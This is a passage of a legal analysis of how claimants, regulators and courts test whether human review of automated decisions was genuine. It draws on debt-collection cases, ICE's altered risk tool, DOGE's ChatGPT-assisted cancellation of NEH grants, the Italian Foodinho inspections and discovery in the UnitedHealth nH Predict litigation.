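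Bock's judgment was for $1,000 in damages, a sum the parties agreed on and the most the statute allows an individual without proof of actual loss. In 2016 the appeals court set the judgment aside without ruling on attorney review. The Supreme Court had just tightened the rules on standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury, and the appeals court wanted McNulty to consider whether Bock had. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, McNulty (2017) found that he had and entered the judgment again. The Supreme Court made standing even harder to establish in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), so a similar plaintiff today would need to think more about how to prove that the empty review harmed them.

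### What the settlements required

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, does not have to prove an injury of its own in this way. It pursued two high-volume firms and settled with both. JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill* describes its lawsuit against one of them, the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates. The CFPB alleged that the firm filed over 350,000 collection suits between 2009 and 2013 with only eight to 16 lawyers, who rarely spent more than a minute on each suit. According to the CFPB, one lawyer signed more than 130,000 suits in two years. Hanna and its partners agreed at the end of 2015 to pay $3.1 million.

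Pressler & Pressler settled with the CFPB in 2016. The CFPB found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm and two partners had to pay $1 million, and New Century, a debt buyer that used the firm, $1.5 million. The firm had filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, so its penalty came to a few dollars per lawsuit at most. No court tested the figures in either case at trial.

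Both settlements changed who would have to produce evidence in a later dispute. Smith Debnam's *Law Firm Assessed $3.1 Million Fine* explains that before filing a suit, the Hanna lawyer in charge must log in to the debtor's account in the case management system, which creates a record of the review. The lawyer must also review documents about the debt and check specific points, such as whether the time limit for suing has passed. Pressler must keep electronic records showing that it follows proper procedures. These duties bind only the firms that settled. In 2019 the Bureau proposed a general rule that would have protected lawyers who personally reviewed a case before filing, but it left that provision out of the final rule in 2020.

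### Why the Bureau lost against Weltman

But the Bureau lost its case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm that sent 4.2 million demand letters between July 2011 and October 2017. The letters carried the firm's name and the words "Attorneys at Law". After a four-day trial, district judge Nugent (2018) ruled for the firm in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*.

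The Bureau had to prove three points on the balance of probabilities: that an unsophisticated debtor would think the firm was acting as a lawyer, that its lawyers were not meaningfully involved in collecting the debt, and that this false impression would influence whether the debtor paid. Its case on the second point seemed strong, because the firm admitted that its lawyers did not review each account before a letter went out or form a view on whether the debt was valid.

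But two of the Bureau's three witnesses worked for Weltman, and their testimony helped the firm. Its compliance officer, a lawyer, testified that lawyers vetted the clients, wrote the letters, designed the automated checks and supervised the staff. The director of consumer collections, who was not a lawyer, said that he and his team dealt with lawyers every day. The defence then called two more of the firm's lawyers, who gave similar evidence. An advisory jury found that the letters were misleading but that the Bureau had not disproved meaningful involvement. Judge Nugent was not bound by these findings and accepted only the second.

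The Bureau's other witness, whom Nugent did not find credible, was a marketing professor who had surveyed 634 people. Of those who saw the real letter, 40% thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, as did 20% of those who saw a version that offered "collection services" instead. The survey did not define "reviewed". The professor admitted delegating much of the survey work but said he had been "meaningfully involved" because others worked under his supervision, an argument similar to Weltman's defence.

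| | *Bock* | *Weltman* |
|---|---|---|
| What the debtor received | A lawsuit signed by a named lawyer | A letter signed in the firm's name |
| Lawyers' contact with the individual case beforehand | Four seconds | None |
| Main evidence of empty review | Computer records, the lawyer's own statement, documents nobody had read | The firm's admissions and a consumer survey |
| Main evidence for the firm | Checks by software and non-lawyers | Testimony that lawyers designed and supervised the process |
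| Result | Debtor won without a trial | Bureau lost after a trial |

Weltman won, although its lawyers were the ones who had no contact with the individual case, partly because its letters implied something different from a lawsuit. A lawyer who signs a lawsuit certifies under court rules that he has read it and made reasonable inquiries, and Weltman's own policy required a lawyer to review an account before anyone sued. Its letters did not mention legal action or claim that a lawyer had examined the account.

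The two judges also asked different questions. McNulty looked for a lawyer's judgment about Bock's case, while Nugent looked for lawyers' involvement in "the debt collection process" and counted approving templates and designing checks as involvement. Nugent's approach is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, in which the lawyer lost despite having approved the template and procedure, although the Weltman letters did not carry an individual lawyer's signature. A New York court might well have decided *Weltman* differently.

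The Bureau would have lost even if it had proved that the review was empty, because Nugent found no evidence that the references to lawyers influenced anyone's decision to pay. That finding is the least convincing part of the ruling. According to Weltman's own training materials, some consumers might have paid a debt first because a law firm was better placed to sue. But the Bureau did not cite a single call in which a consumer was confused, although the firm had handed over more than a million recordings.

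The same difference can decide a case about automated decisions. Evidence like Weltman's may be a good defence for an insurer that tells customers "doctors oversee our claims system", but it would not support the statement "a doctor reviewed your claim".

### Why it is harder to question officials

Unlike Pressler, a government body benefits from the presumption of regularity, under which US courts assume that officials have carried out their duties properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. If an official writes that she considered an application individually, the applicant has to overcome that statement as well as carry the ordinary burden of proof.

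The Supreme Court has also restricted the most direct way to do so, which is to question the official who made the decision. Livestock agents in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees they could charge without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Court held that this was a valid complaint, because "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself. By the time the dispute returned in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Court said that he should never have had to answer these questions, and that courts should not probe an official's mental processes.

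An official who signs whatever a subordinate or a program puts in front of her breaches the 1936 rule, but under the 1941 rule a claimant normally cannot ask her whether she did this.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) sets out the main exceptions to the rule against questioning officials about their decisions. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The Supreme Court held that if officials recorded their findings at the time, a claimant must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning the officials. If they did not, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision effectively. The Court also refused to rely on explanations officials had written for the lawsuit.

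The second exception could matter more for automated decisions, because missing reasons are easier to show than bad faith. If an agency's file contains only a risk score and the word "approved", a claimant can argue that no findings exist and that the official must explain her decision. An agency can counter this argument by having its software write reasons for every case. Those reasons would look like findings made at the time, so a claimant might need evidence of bad faith to find out whether the official had read them.

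### Statistics against an agency's denial

Challengers can use statistics to avoid having to ask officials what they were thinking. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, people in immigration detention in New York used them to challenge US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The law required ICE officers to decide individually whether each person they arrested was dangerous or likely to abscond. The detainees said that since mid-2017 the New York office had refused to release nearly everyone.

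ICE used risk assessment software that originally could recommend detention, release, release on bond (a payment that the person loses if they fail to appear), or referral to a supervisor. The detainees alleged that ICE had altered it in 2015 so that it no longer recommended bond, and in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release. ICE replied that a supervisor made the final decision in every case, and argued that this made each decision an individual one.

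The detainees' expert, David Hausman, analysed ICE's records of its decisions from 2013 to September 2019. The figures below come from Judge Hellerstein's published opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*. The percentages combine release and bond.

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3,946 of 13,532 (29%) | 113 of 6,901 (1.6%) |
| Cases the tool rated low risk | 409 of 874 (47%) | 12 of 322 (3.7%) |

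The low-risk group is the most informative because ICE arresting more dangerous people would not explain its high detention rate. The tool rated these people as posing little danger and unlikely to abscond, but ICE still detained 96% of them after June 2017. The detainees' lawyers later said that ICE had also changed the tool to rate more people as risks. If so, the people still rated as low risk should have been safer than before, which makes the fall in releases even harder to explain.

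ICE relied on a sworn statement from the deputy director of its New York office, who denied that such a policy existed and said officers considered individual circumstances. He pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that these figures could not explain a sudden change in 2017 unless that share had also jumped at about that time, which ICE did not claim. He acknowledged that courts owe agencies deference, but wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". The lack of a written policy did not matter, since a court can infer one from what an agency does.

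Other courts had drawn the same kind of inference. Hellerstein cites a 2018 case in which four ICE offices denied between 92% and 100% of parole applications, although ICE had previously granted more than 90% of asylum seekers parole. In an older case, the Federal Communications Commission had applied a schedule of fines in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight.

The detainees in *Velesaca* needed more than high rates. They also had a comparison over time and a group that the agency itself considered low risk, and ICE offered no plausible alternative explanation. They had no data for their separate claim that ICE ignored disabilities, so the judge accepted ICE's assurance and the claim failed. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for which the detainees only had to show that they were likely to win.

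Statistics of this kind show how an office decides, but not who would have been released after a genuine review. The lead plaintiff, Jose Velesaca, had two drink-driving convictions, and an immigration judge who considered his case separately also refused to release him. That did not weaken the claim, because the detainees were asking for lawful decisions, not a particular result. Someone seeking compensation for wrongful detention would also need evidence about their own case.

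The detainees could make this argument only because they had the data. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which represented them, had to sue ICE under the Freedom of Information Act to get it, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The tool's algorithm was not public until Evans and Koulish (2020) described how it worked in *Manipulating Risk*, after ICE had used the tool for about eight years.

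It was also hard to tell whether ICE complied with the injunction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* records that ICE appealed and then withdrew its appeal, and that the detainees asked the court in December 2020 to enforce the order. In that request, NYCLU (2020) said that ICE had created a form, sent one guidance email and held two short training sessions, but still used the altered tool. ICE's representative had testified that it had not identified any substantive policy to change. This is one side's account, but ICE had always denied having such a policy, so it had little reason to look for one. The parties settled in 2022. In NYCLU's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), ICE promised to make individual decisions and not to adopt a blanket policy against release, as it had said it was already doing.

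### Grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

Litigation over cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) has produced direct testimony about the use of AI. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued, arguing among other things that nobody had considered the grants individually. The recipients received materially identical notices within three days.

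The plaintiffs obtained emails and spreadsheets, and in January 2026 they questioned two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that had taken over the exercise. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a plaintiff, the evidence showed that DOGE had used ChatGPT to identify grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to inform the cancellation decisions. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* reports the court's finding that the AI tools flagged grants for terms such as "history", "culture" and "identity". These words are a poor filter at this agency, because the statute that created it lists history among the humanities and directs it to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture.

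The government argued in its defence that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* quotes the judge's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Organisations in these disputes usually argue the opposite, that a person made the decision. An official who adopts a program's output remains responsible for it, however little she thought about it.

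The plaintiffs won on 7 May 2026, when McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The ruling did not rest on the review being too thin, but the finding on authority is the most relevant to human review. By law, the NEH's chair decides on grants after advice from a council of experts. The acting chairman sent the letters, but on the undisputed evidence DOGE employees had effectively chosen which grants to cancel, so the person named on the letters had not made the decision, as in *Clomon*.

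The NEH's current acting chairman, Adam Wolfson, testified that grant applications normally go through expert panels, staff and the council before they reach the chair. The chair follows the council's advice more than 90% of the time because chairs trust the earlier review. The process is still meaningful despite this high rate of agreement, since several groups of people have examined the application by then. The judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

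### When nobody made up their mind

An Australian court reached the opposite conclusion on whether an authority must stand by what its software produces. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter from the tax office offering to accept about $839,000, which it said included interest, if he paid by a certain date. He paid on time, and the tax office then demanded further interest. It explained that an officer had entered details into a template, the computer had generated the letter, and nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest.

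Two of the three judges in the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They thought a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and that the letter was only the outward sign. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the law had to adapt as authorities increasingly decide by computer, and that people should be able to rely on what looks like an official decision.

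Claimants usually struggle to prove that human judgment was missing, but here its absence helped the authority. The authority's own officer was the best witness to what he had not decided, and the taxpayer had no good way to contradict him. If courts elsewhere followed the majority, a public body could say that a person had decided when someone challenged an automated refusal, and that nobody had when it regretted an automated concession. The court's treatment of ChatGPT in the NEH case seems better on this point, although that court was deciding whether the government had violated the Constitution, not whether a letter was binding.

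### Should the burden move to whoever holds the records?

The main argument for moving the burden of proof to the organisation is that it holds most of the relevant facts. The Amsterdam District Court used this argument against Facebook. The present US rule, under which the claimant has to prove that a review was not genuine, can also make an organisation that records nothing about its reviews safer than one that, like Pressler, records everything. US courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence it had a duty to preserve, but generally not for never creating any.

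American law sometimes puts the burden on the more powerful party. The Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid Wins Appellate Court Victory in Velasco Lopez v. Decker* (2020) reports that in October 2020 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the government must justify the prolonged detention of certain immigrants with clear and convincing evidence. The government had to prove that a detainee was dangerous or likely to abscond, not that an officer had reviewed the case properly. But the effect is similar, because an agency that has to justify the result can't rely on a bare statement that someone considered it.

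However, under a reversed burden, an organisation whose reviewer was careful but took no notes would lose and be held liable for a wrong it did not commit. Organisations would respond by producing more records, and software can generate a plausible explanation for each case at almost no cost. Public bodies make so many decisions that lawsuits over even a small share of them could occupy a great many officials. Discovery also makes the problem less serious than in the Netherlands. Bock and the NEH plaintiffs won without any change in the burden because they could make the other side hand over its evidence. A discovery order against UnitedHealth may help its policyholders in the same way.

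That last argument is sound but limited, because discovery helps only plaintiffs whose cases get that far. The Maryland case did not, and few people will spend years in court to recover $1,000.

A better solution is probably to move only the burden of substantiation. US courts have done something similar in employment discrimination cases since 1973. The worker first shows basic facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then give a reason for its decision. The worker still has to prove that this reason is false and that discrimination was the real reason. In a case about human review, a claimant might show that software recommended the decision and that the organisation almost always follows its recommendations. The organisation would then have to give a specific account of the review. If it failed to, the court could infer that no real review took place. Otherwise, the claimant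 would have to prove that the account was false. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did something close to this with Uber.

It would not have helped the Bureau in *Weltman*, where the firm admitted that no lawyer had looked at the individual accounts. The dispute was about what the firm had implied to debtors, which no rule on the burden of proof can settle.

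## How regulators, courts and others obtain the evidence

Regulators and judges have the strongest powers to make an organisation hand over evidence about its human review, but they need a reason to use them. Investigators therefore tend to start with requests that need few resources and no permission, then use the answers to justify more intrusive ones.

### What the person affected can ask for

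Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The request is free, and they do not have to give a reason. The controller normally has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist was entitled to a free copy (C-307/22).

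The most useful data for the refused loan applicant are the log entries for her own file. In C-579/21, also from 2023, a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when staff had consulted it and why. He could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. So the applicant can ask, without suing anyone, whether somebody opened her file between the application and the refusal. If nobody did, she has most of the evidence she needs. She may also be able to get the reviewer's notes, because the Court decided in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data (C-434/16).

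She can't use an access request to get the bank's general instructions, its caseload figures or other applicants' files, because they are not data about her. The request can show what happened in her case, but she can compare it with others only if many people make requests and pool the answers.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The agency cited trade secrets and would not fully explain the check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency could not meet this duty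 by giving her a complex formula, but it might do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court also held that a controller relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule, as an Austrian provision had done.

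The ruling is about explaining software, but the explanation can also be evidence of whether people genuinely reviewed the software's output. If the bank can state exactly what income would have turned the refusal into an approval, a reviewer's judgement can't have had much effect on the decision.

A bank that says a human made the decision will probably reply that this part of Article 15 does not apply. Metikoš criticised this circularity in the Uber rulings. The applicant can partly avoid the problem by asking for the log entries and notes first, because her right to a copy of her data doesn't depend on how the bank made its decision.

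Controllers also resist by answering late or incompletely, as Uber did even after a court order. In the UK, they need only make a "reasonable and proportionate" search. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting controllers refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. If that becomes law, controllers will no doubt argue that preparing a lawsuit is such a purpose.

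### Public records, legislatures and insiders

Freedom of information laws generally apply only to public bodies, but anyone can use them to ask for instructions, contracts and statistics on everyone's cases. The detention data in *Velesaca* came from such a request, though only after a lawsuit.

US agencies do not have to create new records to answer a freedom of information request, so asking for named fields from an existing database is safer than asking for "the override rate". British authorities can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 24 hours of work in central government, or 18 elsewhere. An agency may also say that the details belong to its software supplier. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a US agency can withhold commercial information that the supplier keeps private without showing that disclosure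 would substantially harm the supplier.

A legislature can also investigate private companies, and its committees can often compel them to produce documents. In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how private insurers that provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, denied patients care after a hospital stay. According to Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues' *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the report found that the company's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022.

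That rise followed the arrival in July 2019 of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care. But naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the program, started managing these claims for UnitedHealth the same month, so the figures alone don't show how much of the rise was due to the software and how much to a new and perhaps stricter manager.

The committee's findings were still useful to the people suing UnitedHealth. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March cites the report as a reason to make the company produce records from before it used the software. (The judge's footnote dates the report to 2022, which may confuse anyone trying to find it.) A private claimant cannot make a committee investigate, and a committee may lose interest after the next election. But its report is public, unlike most of what litigants obtain from each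 other.

Employees and journalists sometimes uncover evidence before regulators and courts do. The news site STAT reported on naviHealth in March 2023, eight months before the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), naviHealth's internal documents showed that the company had a target for keeping patients' stays close to the software's projections. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the projections. An outsider would be unlikely to guess that such a target existed, but a plaintiff who knows of one can specifically request the disciplinary records.

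A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of data protection law from retaliation, and the UK has its own protections for whistleblowers. The organisation will usually answer that a leaked document is a draft, or that it comes from one team and nobody followed it. That may be true, so an investigator should try to obtain the official copy, the later versions and the emails that circulated it.

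### What regulators can demand

A person who has collected some evidence can complain to a data protection authority, which has much stronger powers to obtain evidence. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the authority order a controller to provide any information the authority needs, audit the controller, and access its data, premises and equipment. National law sets the procedure for entering premises. A controller that refuses access risks a fine in the GDPR's higher band.

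The UK regulator can send an information notice to demand answers and documents, or an assessment notice to inspect how an organisation handles data. It can also ask a judge for a search warrant. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two powers that suit disputes about human review. The regulator can require current or former staff to attend an interview and answer questions, and it can make an organisation pay for a report by an approved expert. Destroying or falsifying information to frustrate an information or assessment notice is a crime.

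Interviews matter because reviewers know things that aren't documented, such as whether anyone ever disagreed with the software and what happened to them afterwards. However, the complainant has no right to attend or choose the questions, and the regulator may decide not to investigate.

Organisations can withhold their lawyers' advice. They can also object to incriminating themselves, although in EU competition cases that protection is narrow for companies. A company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but the authority can't force it to admit an infringement. If courts apply the same rule in data protection cases, a regulator should ask "Who opened this file, and when?" and avoid "Was your review meaningful?" The factual question is better anyway, because the other encourages the organisation to have a lawyer write the answer.

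### What the inspectors took from Foodinho

The Italian authority, the Garante, has twice investigated Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy on a platform that belongs to its Spanish parent. The first inspection was in July 2019. The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a Foodinho rider, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022, and the press reported that the company had disconnected his account.

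Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records six days of inspection between December 2022 and July 2023. A special unit of Italy's financial police did the first four. The inspectors had a head of operations log in to the platform and recorded what appeared on the screen.

Galassi's account had the status "DISABLED (Reason-other)". Staff had to choose a reason when disabling an account, and death was not one of the options. Foodinho said that an employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent its standard deactivation message by mistake. The status fits that explanation, because software enforcing a rule would presumably have recorded which rule the rider had broken. Foodinho also submitted a report in which an expert said that activating or deactivating an account always requires manual action, but an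 employee can take that action without considering whether the rider deserves to lose the account.

At the second visit, an operations analyst searched the system and found that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 Italian accounts in 2022 and blocked 53,861, or about 17 deactivations and 148 blocks a day. The second figure exceeds the 36,545 riders who, according to Foodinho, had made a delivery that year, perhaps because the search counted repeated blocks or unused accounts. An investigator would want to know which before dividing either figure by the number of reviewers.

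Staff then explained the procedures for suspensions and blocks. When Foodinho suspected fraud or another breach, it suspended the rider's account and emailed the rider, who had six days to respond. If the rider responded, the operations team analysed the response and either restored the account or sent a termination letter. If the rider did not respond, Foodinho sent the letter after the six days. Foodinho used blocks for matters such as an expired document or undeposited cash. The company said that the first notice of a block was automated and that staff afterwards checked the documents the rider sent in.

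This account includes much that a written policy might have hidden. Foodinho admitted that one step was automatic. It also did not mention anyone examining a case when the rider didn't reply, so the next question should have been how many of the 6,369 riders had replied. In a later written answer, the company said it periodically searched its own systems to find some of the riders it would write to, so the first suspicion against a rider could come from a database query.

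The inspectors also found "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" among the platform's possible reasons for blocking an account. Foodinho said it did not use either in Italy and had asked its parent company to remove them. A count of blocks by reason, from the same system, would show whether Foodinho had used them in Italy.

The inspections also revealed how Foodinho calculated each rider's "excellence score", which determined who could book shifts first. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, the first inspection found a formula in which customers' ratings counted for 15%. By 2023 the formula had changed and its weights varied by city. In Florence, the number of deliveries counted for 45%, customers' ratings for 33%, work at busy times for 17%, and missed shifts for 5%. Riders could not have worked this out from the app, partly because the system also rescaled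 each result against those of all the other riders in the city.

The Garante examined Foodinho's systems directly and established that they scored riders and assigned orders automatically, without giving riders a way to obtain human intervention or contest the result (QuotidianoPiù, 2024). Enforcement Tracker lists Article 22(3) among the provisions that the company breached and puts the fine at €5 million. Foodinho did not contest the measures and said it would pay a reduced fine, according to the University of Padua's Centro Diritti Umani. In its first decision, in 2021, the Garante had already found that the company had no procedure for human intervention and ordered it to protect riders' rights, according to GRC World Forums.

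Foodinho postponed some answers and supplied them in writing two weeks after each of the first two rounds of visits, though it did not refuse to cooperate. Companies can reasonably need time to check facts, but written answers are easier to polish. An inspector who wants an unprepared answer should ask while the employee is still logged in.

The method has limits. The decision came almost two years after the visits began in December 2022. A live screen shows the system only as it is on the day of the visit, so inspectors need logs or archived versions to establish what a reviewer saw a year earlier. The inspectors also learned much more about how Foodinho's system worked than about how carefully its operations team read the riders' replies.

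### Discovery against UnitedHealth

US discovery is slower than an inspection but can reveal more about an organisation's motives. The most informative example so far is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

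The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse further care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare statute overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Whether they did is a question of fact that a court can answer without deciding whether each patient needed care.

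UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff at naviHealth. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or similar professionals, can approve care but not refuse it. About 122 medical directors, all physicians, make every refusal on medical grounds, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help set when they check whether the patient still needs care.

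Even on this account, the software affects when a case is considered for refusal. A doctor may decide every referred case independently, and the program may still influence which cases reach the doctor and how soon. The coordinators' records are therefore as relevant as the doctors'.

#### Eight patients or everyone

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the eight named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then ask for summary judgment, and the plaintiffs would get evidence about other patients only if their claims survived that motion.

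Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins refused in the court's *Order* (2025) of 8 September. UnitedHealth's promised savings assumed that it would win at the first stage, and if it lost, the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. She also expected endless disputes over whether a document concerned the eight or everyone, since much of the evidence would concern both. UnitedHealth had resisted discovery at several earlier points and had asked for this split only after the ruling that partly went against it. (The company later said that its proposal had been broader than the plaintiffs claimed.)

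The refusal matters beyond this case because a few files seldom prove that human review was token. Evidence from many patients can show whether denials followed the program's projections, and whether that pattern varied by doctor or date.

#### The order of 9 March 2026

The parties were soon back in court over what UnitedHealth had to produce. In January 2026, the plaintiffs complained that, until two days before they filed their motion, the company had produced only what it would have produced under the plan Elkins had rejected. UnitedHealth answered a week later that the requests were a "fishing expedition" and that it had already handed over more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. Elkins considered the disputed requests in seven categories.

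| Category | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and procedures | Policies and training for claims at skilled nursing facilities from January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Documents on two other types of facility, and on compliance with general medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its aims and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
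| Business and finance | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and projected savings on them | General value, revenue and profit figures |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations into nH Predict or other AI used on these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms and AI tools |
| Incentives | Performance, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
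| Oversight | The AI Review Board's files on nH Predict and the names of its members | Nothing |
| Staff | Names and contact details of those involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, and names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of thousands of others |

The date range may be the most valuable part of the ruling. UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 2019 because it had not yet used nH Predict. Elkins held that this made the earlier records relevant, since they could show whether training, incentives, discipline and denials changed when the software arrived. Without those records, the company could say that almost any instruction reflected how it had always worked.

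She treated the development of the software differently from its code. A claim about human review rarely depends on how a program calculates its estimate. A presentation to executives on how the program would save money by shortening stays is better evidence than the code of whether the company wanted its doctors to disagree with the program. A plaintiff who claimed that the estimates were biased or wrong would have a stronger argument for seeing the code.

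The order on staff names is a sensible compromise. UnitedHealth had named only the medical directors who reviewed the eight plaintiffs' claims, while the plaintiffs wanted the names of everyone involved. The judge settled on a sample of 300 patients, which let the plaintiffs find witnesses without making the company trace thousands of people. A random sample of all the refusals would be better than one the company selected, because the company's sample might include patients whose reviewers were unusually careful.

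The plaintiffs lost their request for documents on two types of facility, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, because a naviHealth witness had sworn that the company did not use nH Predict there and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. A party asking for documents has to show that they are relevant, so even weak contrary evidence, such as one patient's letter or a former employee's statement, might have changed the result.

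#### How long it took

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply but needed more time. Its lawyers told the court that records going back nearly nine years were difficult to collect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In the *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026), Elkins then extended the deadline to 6 May for the staff names and the investigation files, and to 20 May for one further set of personnel records. The plaintiffs had first asked for documents on 16 May 2025, so some took a year to arrive. By July 2026 William Hull, one of the eight plaintiffs, had died, and Asp and Riebel's *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to let his executors take his place.

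In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to the government to set the price of its Medicare plans. They argue that customers overpaid for a review by doctors that they did not get. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they accuse the company of refusing to answer unless they accepted a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence. The defence concerns damages, so it would not help UnitedHealth prove that anyone reviewed a claim.

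No court has yet decided who or what made the decisions. The May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September the court moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule, so the trial may well be later.

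ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* points out that the discovery material will not be public, so other patients may learn little from the case for now. Someone suing another insurer can copy the plaintiffs' requests and cite the judge's reasons, but will have to obtain the evidence again.

### European courts and the Platform Work Directive

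Few European courts would order disclosure on this scale. In the Netherlands, for example, a party with a sufficient interest can demand data that the other side holds, but must specify which data it wants. English courts go further and normally require each side to disclose documents that harm its case as well as those that support it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) will give platform workers a stronger right to evidence. It covers companies such as Uber and Glovo that organise work through an app, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 11 November 2024, two days before the second Foodinho decision (Eurofound, *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, 2024). Under Article 21, national courts and authorities must be able to order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence under its control. Courts must also be able to order the disclosure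 of confidential information, with measures to protect it, so a platform can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets.

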